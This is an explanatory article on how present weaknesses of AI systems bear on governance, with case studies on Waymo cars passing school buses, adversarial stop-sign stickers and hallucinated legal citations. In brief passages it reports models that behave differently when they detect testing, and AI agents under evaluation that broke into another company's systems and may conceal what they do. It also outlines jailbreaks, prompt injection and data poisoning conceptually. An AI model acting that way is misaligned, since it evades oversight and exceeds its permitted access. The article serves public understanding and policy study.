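# Present weaknesses of AI systems as a reason for governance, and how research responds to them

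## What counts as a weakness of an AI system, and how it becomes a case for rules

AI systems sometimes fail in ways their makers did not intend. Some failures happen in ordinary use, and others happen because somebody provokes them. Self-driving cars have driven past school buses stopped for children, lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot made up, and text hidden in a web page has made AI assistants act against their users' interests. A weakness is a persistent tendency to fail in such ways. Many researchers work to remove these weaknesses, and governments, courts and researchers also cite them as reasons for rules. How well a weakness supports a particular rule depends above all on which part of the system failed and whether anyone could have fixed it beforehand.

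### Models, systems and agents

Most current AI is built on a model, a large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples in the data. A language model, for instance, learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text. The largest language models have billions or trillions of weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter.

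Hardly anyone uses an AI model on its own. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop held in July 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme. It uses "model" to mean only the trained numbers, and "AI system" to mean the model plus everything around it, including sensors, hardware, hand-written rules and the software that prepares the input. The distinction matters because a system can do damage even when its model behaves exactly as it always has, for example when someone connects the system to files it doesn't need. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions, such as browsing, running code or sending messages, with little human input.

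The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established, describes AI systems in its preliminary report as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the machines, and pointed to a passage in which the panel itself traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. The objection is fair, because a system's weaknesses can usually be traced to someone who chose the training data or decided what the system could access.

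### Failures with and without an attacker

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should when nobody is attacking it. Security concerns the failures that an attacker causes, and a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. Robustness, which is part of both, is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. Developers also add safeguards meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output.

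Either kind of failure can arise in four places. Many of the examples below come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts.

| Where it enters | With no attacker | With an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data lack situations that the system later meets (distribution shift). | Someone plants material in the data so that the model misbehaves (data poisoning), sometimes only when a chosen trigger is present (a backdoor). |
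| The model | Training rewards something close to what developers want, but not quite that. A language model learns fluent text more easily than true text, and presents false statements as fact (hallucination). | Someone retrains a downloaded open-weight model until its safeguards are gone. |
| Input at use | An unusual input, such as a photograph with odd background lighting, produces a wrong answer. | Someone alters an input so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example), words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse (a jailbreak), or hides instructions in content that the system will read (prompt injection). |
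| Tools and permissions | An agent sends a user's private image to an outside service. | Someone who has hijacked an agent uses whatever access the agent holds. |

One incident can fall under several rows. When hidden text hijacks an agent, the text enters as input and works because the model does not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from material it is only meant to read. The damage is then done through the agent's permissions, so engineers who cannot fix the model may still be able to limit the harm by removing permissions.

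Some cases are also hard to place in one column or the other. Musser and colleagues gave the example of a person whose sunglasses defeat a facial recognition system. The person may be attacking the system, or may be wearing sunglasses because it is sunny. A security team therefore cannot always tell from the input alone whether it is dealing with an attack or a defect.

### Why a learned flaw differs from a software bug

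When someone reports that an ordinary program fails on a certain input, a programmer typically traces the failure to a few lines of code, rewrites them, runs the tests again and releases a new version. This fixes the failure in every updated copy.

Musser and colleagues listed four ways in which AI departs from this pattern. A flaw arises from the interaction between the training data and the training method, so there is no faulty line of code to find, and developers can seldom foresee the flaw before training. Removing it may require retraining, which can be expensive or impossible and can make the model worse at its normal work. Flaws appear and disappear as companies update models or adapt them for different devices, so a repair that works on one version may not work on the next. And, as with the sunglasses, people disagree about what counts as a vulnerability.

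Later research has confirmed the point about retraining. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers collect successful attacks and train the model further on the right response to each. The model learns to handle those attacks, but it may not learn the general lesson. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training, and others in which safeguards failed when the user wrote in a language rare in the training data. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attackers keep looking for new methods as developers train against the ones they have seen.

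Testing also cannot show that a repair is complete. In red teaming, developers and outside specialists attack a system with permission and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. Suppose a repaired model withstands all 10,000 attempts. A standard rule of thumb (3/*n*, for *n* independent trials without a failure) then puts the true failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the model will meet later. That assumption fails in an adaptive attack, where someone who knows the defence designs inputs to get past it. Attackers have many inputs to choose from, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^470 different prompts of just 100 fragments. Some models can now also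 tell a test from real use and behave differently in each, which further weakens the evidence.

Nobody can test ordinary software exhaustively either, but a programmer can read the code and reason about what it will do, and can prove what some small, critical programs will do. According to Bengio and colleagues, comparable proofs do not yet scale to large models, and methods for explaining why a model produced a given output remain unreliable.

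The workshop participants concluded that if a full repair is impossible, companies will more often leave systems with known vulnerabilities online and try to contain the consequences.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes the view that AI flaws are not special because only outcomes matter. On this view, a command that leaks private data exploits a vulnerability, whether in a database or a language model. The paper also examines the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Such a policy sets out which flaws outside researchers may report and, in some cases, what the company will pay for them. Of the vendors, 36% had no policy, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The paper classes 46 vendors as proactive because they specified which AI reports they accept. Another 115 accepted reports but did not mention AI, and 103 either rejected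 AI reports or had no channel for them.

Where policies did deal with AI flaws, vendors put model extraction (copying a model by querying it) in scope 90% of the time, adversarial examples 80% and prompt injection 71%. They included harmful output only 45% of the time, jailbreaks 27% and hallucination 17%. A plausible explanation is that companies invite reports of flaws they can fix and exclude those they regard as part of how the product works. An exclusion does not prove neglect, since a company may handle hallucinations through a different team. But Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents and found that most public incidents concerned harmful content, the area where vendors were least willing to take reports.

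### What official assessments name

Bengio and colleagues sort reliability problems into five groups: hallucination, basic reasoning errors, failure on unfamiliar inputs, misuse of tools by agents, and breakdowns among several agents working together. They cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. They treat prompt injection separately, as a failure that attackers cause. They judge that systems have become more reliable since January 2025, but that no combination of methods yet makes them reliable enough for critical uses. They add that computer scientists cannot offer robust, quantified assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, although mature safety-critical industries often have to provide such assurance.

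Their evidence ends in December 2025, and parts of it are out of date. They estimated that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human about half an hour. By July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was citing a study in which the length of such tasks doubled every four to seven months. The weaknesses the panel listed had changed much less. They were unreliability, factual errors, difficulty with long multi-step projects, and uneven performance across languages. The panel put more weight on who checks the systems. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own products and choose most of the results that governments see, so assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill".

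A third assessment from the same month, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), sets out what researchers should work on next. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its list includes hidden instructions that hijack agents, the gap between how agents perform in tests and in real use, and open-weight models whose safeguards users can remove. It also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

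These three documents agree on a good deal, but they were written by overlapping groups of people. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee in Singapore, and several others contributed to more than one of the documents. The agreement shows what a well-connected group of specialists believes, and probably deserves somewhat less weight than agreement among three separate inquiries would.

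*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers, over three rounds. For each risk, the experts estimated the probability of five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave separate estimates for a scenario in which organisations carry on as now and one in which they adopt pragmatic mitigations.

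Lack of robustness was one of the 24 risks but not one of the top five, which were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. In the scenario with mitigations, the experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe but only five risks more than 10%. Lack of robustness was not among those five, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%, which is high for a risk outside the top five. However, these figures average the experts' personal judgements and are not measured frequencies, and a purely financial loss can count as a catastrophe. The categories also overlap. "Competitive dynamics", to which the experts gave a 16.6% chance of catastrophe if nothing changes, includes companies rushing out unsafe and error-prone systems, so part of the concern about unreliable AI may be counted there.

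### The argument for rules

Moving from a weakness to a rule takes an argument, and it is possible to state it as four premises:

1. The weakness exists in deployed systems, and not only in laboratories.
2. Developers cannot remove it in time, or will not.
3. The harm falls on people who did not choose the risk.
4. A public rule would reduce the harm.

The evidence of weaknesses in deployed systems has grown. In 2022 the CSET participants knew mostly of attacks in research settings, with a few signs of attacks elsewhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference, judged that misuse, false information and risks to critical systems had already done considerable real harm. That judgement covers broad categories, and whether a particular weakness causes harm in practice remains open until someone shows it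 outside the laboratory, because a high attack success rate in an experiment is weak evidence of how often anyone tries the attack in the field.

The second premise joins two claims that call for different rules. If developers know how to remove a flaw but haven't done so, a rule can require them to. If nobody knows how, a rule would have to restrict where people use the system or what it can access. A single event can involve both kinds of flaw. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies the immediate lesson as the neglect of basic cybersecurity, and the graver concern as current training methods, which can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they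 do. Better security practice would address the first problem but not obviously the second.

The experts in the Delphi survey rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to harm, and general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies as the most responsible for acting. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a familiar market failure, in which the price of a product leaves out costs that fall on third parties, such as a person whose image someone else turns into sexual material. But users have a choice that bystanders lack. A lawyer who pastes a chatbot's citations into a brief chose the tool and could have checked the citations, while the lawyer's client and the child getting off the school bus did not choose the systems that put them at risk.

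The claim that a rule would help has the least evidence behind it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed governance instruments at corporate, national and international level and called the evidence that they work in practice "thin". Bengio and colleagues reach much the same view of companies' own risk management. The evidence is thin partly because many of the instruments are new. For now, anyone who argues from a present weakness to a particular rule relies heavily on analogy with aviation, medicines and other regulated fields. The argument as stated also omits the drawbacks of rules. A rule might reduce a harm and still not be worth having if it keeps a useful system from people whose benefit from it would have outweighed that harm.

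### Objections

Some critics expect engineering and markets to deal with the flaws, and there is evidence for this view. Hallucinations have generally become less frequent without any law against them, and Casper and Mindermann count doubts about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting agents, which gives every vendor a commercial reason to improve. Commercial pressure works best when the customer suffers from the failure and can foresee it. It works much less well for bystanders, who buy nothing, and for flaws that only the developer knows about. Competition can also discourage testing, since a company that delays a release to test more may lose customers to one that does not.

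Others hold that existing law is enough. Contract, negligence and criminal law already apply to AI companies, a judge can sanction a careless lawyer without an AI statute, and a road-safety regulator can act on a dangerous car whether a person or software is driving it. Participants in the CSET workshop leaned towards this view. They mostly avoided proposing sweeping legal change, saw no need at that time to amend anti-hacking laws, and asked US agencies to clarify how their current powers applied. They took this position partly because so little was known about attacks on deployed systems, so their advice may not fully apply in 2026. The main difficulty with relying on liability is proof. An injured person may have to trace the harm to a specific design choice, but the company holds the relevant records, and responsibility is spread across the developer of the model, the firm that built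 a product on it and the business that used the product.

Another worry is that early rules will not work as intended. Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma": governments that act on weak evidence may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Rules can also become outdated. For example, some regimes decide which models need closer attention by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also raise a model's abilities by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a threshold based on training does not account for.

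The dilemma is more serious for some rules than for others. Performance standards depend on engineers being able to measure what the standards require. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems. A duty to report incidents requires less knowledge in advance and produces some of the missing evidence. However, Qiao and colleagues examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so most governments in the sample had no regular way to collect the evidence they might wait for.

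## Self-driving cars that passed stopped school buses

Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Laws across the United States, including in Texas, require traffic to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. Nobody was attacking the cars, and none of them hit a child at a bus. The public record is unusually full for an AI failure, with documents from the road safety regulator, the accident investigator, the school district and Waymo.

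### The violations and the recall

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It paused, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. In its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely, because Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week.

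Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one of them, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that a software update was in place. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Atlanta's schools made a similar request, Education Week (2026) reported.

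Four days after the letter, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). In a recall of this kind, the company formally declares a safety defect and describes the remedy, but no car goes back to a garage. The remedy here was a software update that the cars had already received. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that the update reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, so the five violations after 5 November may have involved cars still running the old software.

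That explanation does not apply to later violations. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January and issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Another car passed a bus on 25 March, according to the Austin radio station Talk1370 (*NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall's fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the software update was complete, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA treats the total number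 of incidents as confidential and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

The Austin figures look better for Waymo than NHTSA's statement does. The district recorded 19 violations by 20 November and about six more in the following fifteen weeks, so the rate fell from 1.5 a week to roughly 0.4. Since most of Austin's known violations predate the fix, the incidents after the fix that make up NHTSA's majority presumably include some in other cities, or some that no bus camera caught. The period after the fix was also much longer than the period before it. Both records are consistent with an update that made violations rarer but did not end them. A proper test would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters, but the incident count is confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

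### Why the cars drove on

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to the recall report, this feature caused no trouble until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road. On this account, the cars recognised the bus but responded wrongly. The recall update gives staying stopped priority over clearing the road.

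Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, does not accept Waymo's account. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car never visibly stops or slows, so it cannot have waited for the bus before driving on. The Austin district's transport director likewise told School Transportation News that some cars had not stopped at all. Koopman suspects that Waymo had moved towards end-to-end learning, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions. He expects such a system to be hard to correct in unusual cases. He acknowledges that this part is speculation, but Waymo's explanation still does not fit many of the videos.

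At least one later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Despite clear daylight, it needed help to recognise the flashing school bus, so it sent a question to a remote assistant, a worker who advises cars when a scene is unclear: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could not have prevented this.

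### Rare scenes and what test miles can show

When a self-driving car that usually drives well fails in an odd situation, the standard explanation is distribution shift, meaning that the car has met something its training data lacked. Engineers speak of a "long tail" of road scenes, many kinds that are each rare but together common. Suppose there are 1,000 such kinds and each occurs once in ten million miles. A fleet that has driven 100 million miles has seen each kind only about ten times, which is not much to learn from. But if the fleet drives two million miles a week, it meets one of these scenes about 200 times a week.

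Two other Waymo recalls fit this description better than the school buses do. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that met an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's notice (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles whose software might let them slow down and then drive into standing water. In June Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, 2026). Stopped school buses are much more common, and if Waymo's account is right, its cars had handled the conflict between waiting and clearing the way until the August release. A kind of shift may still have occurred inside the software, because the part that chooses what to do began to receive predictions unlike earlier ones.

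Mileage is weak evidence about such failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven well under half of that by July 2025. Koopman adds that most of those miles were on earlier versions of the software. The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, so it had been used for very little public driving before the first known violation on 22 September.

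Failures to stop for school buses should also be measured per encounter rather than per mile. If a car meets a loading school bus once in 5,000 miles (an invented figure), then two million miles contain 400 encounters. Even if the cars handled all 400 correctly, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 0.75%, or three violations a week across the fleet.

### Signs altered on purpose

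An attacker can also deliberately make a car misread a scene, using an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. An attacker who knows the model can calculate whether raising or lowering each number makes a wrong answer more likely, then change every number slightly in that direction. Each change is invisible, but the effects add up across the image.

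Altering a real object is harder because the change has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) calculated a pattern of black and white stickers to fool an image classifier across many photographs of a stop sign, then put the stickers on a real sign. The classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. However, the researchers had trained the classifier on a small public collection of American signs, had full access to its weights, and gave it images already cropped to the sign, and no car acted on its output.

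Tests on commercial vehicles have given mixed results. In 2020 Povolny and Trivedi, of the security company McAfee, stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph and began to speed up, although newer versions of the camera were not fooled. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the sign recognition systems of several cars on the market. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but they did not carry over well to others, and overall success was much lower than the academic papers would suggest. One reason was that many commercial systems store a sign in memory after detecting it, so an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign has to fool the camera in nearly every frame as the car approaches. The same memory makes it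 easier to get a car to register a sign that is not there, since a brief success can be enough.

There appears to be no publicly documented crash or traffic violation in which somebody used an adversarial example against a car outside an experiment, although policy papers often cite the altered stop sign as a danger of AI. The documented cases of deliberate interference are much cruder, such as when protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Investigators may have missed some attacks, but a stickered sign would stay on its pole as evidence, and anybody who wants to cause a crash can remove the sign instead, which would also affect human drivers. The sticker experiment is good evidence that models interpret images differently from people, but weak evidence of a present danger on the roads, because the documented failures there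 did not involve an attacker.

### Defences and their limits

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two nested steps:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights, δ the attacker's change, ε the largest change allowed, and L the loss, which measures the model's error. The inner step finds the permitted change to each image that most increases the loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 3.5% to 45.8%, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. By 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues had raised accuracy under attack to about 74%. That is a large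 improvement, but the model still misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, which is far from secure. The training also covers only changes of the type and size that the developers chose.

Redundant sensors also help. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so a sticker that changes a sign's colours does not change the shape lidar detects. A detailed map also shows where the stop signs should be. But an attacker may be able to defeat two sensors together. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed objects whose shape hid them from both, with over 90% success in their tests. Redundancy helps less with school buses, even without an attacker, because they stop in places that road maps don't mark, and lidar cannot detect whether a red light is flashing.

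Scenario testing puts a system through chosen situations, in simulation or on a closed site, without waiting for them to occur on the road. In December 2025 the Austin district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The district reported two or three more violations after that. Such a session may improve how a car recognises flashing lights, but it would probably not have revealed that a remote assistant might give the wrong answer in live traffic.

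Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method for large image models is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. That answer cannot change as long as the total alteration to the image is smaller than

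R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the certified radius. It measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which sets how strong the noise is.
- pA is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the most common answer.
- pB is an upper bound on the share that receive any one other answer.
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p.

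The formula comes from considering the worst possible model. A change of size r can lower the top answer's share no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raise a rival's share no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). R is the value of r at which these two limits are equal. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

That is a small distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which exceeds the radius. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels that shifts each colour value by half its range is a change of about 17. The guarantee is also partly statistical, because the system estimates pA and pB from a sample. A tight estimate can take thousands of runs per image, which is hard to do in the fraction of a second a car has to react. Even when the guarantee holds, the stable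 answer can be wrong. It also covers only how the system reads an image, whereas Waymo attributes the school-bus failure to the decision made afterwards.

### Recalls and crash reports as governance

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA acts mainly when a defect appears. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to hand over video of each incident starting at least 30 seconds before the violation, the software version of each car, recordings of any remote assistance, and a brief explanation of the decisions that led the car to break the law. A company that fails to answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. The recall then put on public record a cause and a date by which the problem should have ended. NHTSA opened the recall query after comparing new incidents with that date.

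Detection worked less well. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and the rule can produce a quick response. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, and that NHTSA opened an inquiry five days later because of a mandatory report. But the rule does not cover a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything. Waymo's own monitoring detected an event on 22 September, yet NHTSA's investigation began with a news story, and much of the later evidence exists because Austin had put cameras on its buses. Requiring companies to report serious traffic violations as well as crashes would close much of this gap, but it would still depend on honest reports. Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, paid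 a $1.5 million penalty in 2024 for leaving important details out of its reports on a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

Nobody ordered Waymo to keep its cars away from school buses while it worked on the problem. Texas barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles in 2017, and the state's authorisation scheme did not start until the end of May 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) notes that the NTSB has no enforcement power, and the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists its Austin inquiry as ongoing. The school district could issue $300 tickets, which Waymo paid on time, and 25 of them come to $7,500. California, by contrast, requires operators to have a state permit, and it suspended Cruise's about three weeks after the pedestrian crash.

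The recall model also relies on features of this industry that other kinds of AI may lack. Waymo owns every affected car and could update all of them within twelve days, and a school bus violation is easy to recognise and count.

### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo mainly answers its critics by citing its overall safety record. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Researchers at Waymo had published a similar figure, 92% fewer, for 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 (Kusano and colleagues, 2025). This is substantial evidence that the cars are safer on average, even though it comes from the company, but the miles in the study were driven before the August release.

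Waymo also said that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses in particular, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The public evidence for this is much thinner. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12%, with a rate of roughly 1% for the area's private cars. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its cars drive far more. NHTSA's figures imply about 1,000 miles per car per week, perhaps four times as much as a typical private car. Adjusting for mileage would cut the gap from twelvefold to about threefold. If weekly violations fell by about two thirds or more after the update, as the Austin counts suggest, Waymo's cars may have ended up near the human average. These numbers are very rough, and the human average is not a high standard. On 12 January, for example, five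 human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car.

Humans seem to learn faster from a ticket. An assistant chief of the Austin school district's police told The Texas Tribune that about 98% of drivers the district ticketed in the autumn term did not receive a second ticket, but that "the Waymos were not learning". Human drivers make their mistakes separately, while a fault in shared software can appear in thousands of cars at once. If Waymo finds a good repair, however, it can reach every car, and the comparison should eventually favour Waymo.

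Koopman's deeper objection is that a good average does not excuse poor performance in a specific situation that any careful driver can handle. Applied strictly, this standard could keep a car off the road for doing badly in one rare situation, even if the car prevents many injuries overall. Halting service for eight hours every school day, as the district asked, would also put pedestrians at more risk if riders switched to human drivers who hit pedestrians more often. But Koopman also suggests narrower measures, such as routing cars away from scheduled bus stops at the times children use them. Austin's district publishes those times and has had a bus-tracking app since 2016, so Waymo could probably have avoided most of the risk to children while keeping most of its service.

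## Invented court cases in legal filings

A language model's mistakes reach a court only when a person files a document containing them, whereas a driverless taxi acts on its own mistakes. Lawyers had a duty to check their sources long before chatbots existed, yet courts have dealt with invented or misrepresented sources in more than 2,000 cases since 2023. These cases are a good test of how far human checking can make up for an unreliable model.

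### From *Mata* to *Ayinde*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York over a personal injury. His lawyers had little access to federal case law through their research subscription, according to Damien Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases*, and used ChatGPT to find precedents. Their brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist, with quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge could not find the decisions, Mata's lawyers filed what they said were copies, which also came from ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* faulted the lawyers for not checking ChatGPT's output and for standing by the cases after the court questioned them. It found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

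Two years later the English High Court considered two such cases together, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). In the first, a trainee barrister acting for a man who needed housing cited five non-existent cases against a London council. One carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases, she drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries of internet search results without realising what they were. The court said that she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, and that either would be contempt of court. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and questions about her supervision remained open, and referred her to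 her regulator. An earlier judge had already ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each.

In the second case, a man claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank did his own legal research, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor filed it unchecked. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One bore the name of the judge deciding the application, which helped persuade the High Court that the solicitor had been careless rather than dishonest.

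### What the count includes

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had identified 2,334 cases involving hallucinated material by late November 2026. He generally adds a case to his database only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on such material. An opponent's allegation is not enough, though he makes some exceptions at his discretion. The material includes invented cases and real authorities that do not support the point at issue. Such authorities appeared in 933 matters when the database listed 2,203, according to Demir (2026) in *Commit or Abstain?*.

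The database cannot include fakes that nobody noticed, or that a judge noticed but did not mention. Its coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to obtain. Other counts differ widely because they follow different rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that at the start of June Charlotin had 1,058 American cases, while the legal database Lexis had attached warnings to 889 decisions and its competitor Westlaw to 797. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) has reached 100 by including suspected cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

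Counts of these cases can also be too high. On 4 December the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief. The brief's author denied using AI to write the passage and could not explain the citations, and the court did not determine where they came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a tracker run by Axis Intelligence, separate from Charlotin's, still listed the case as an AI incident.

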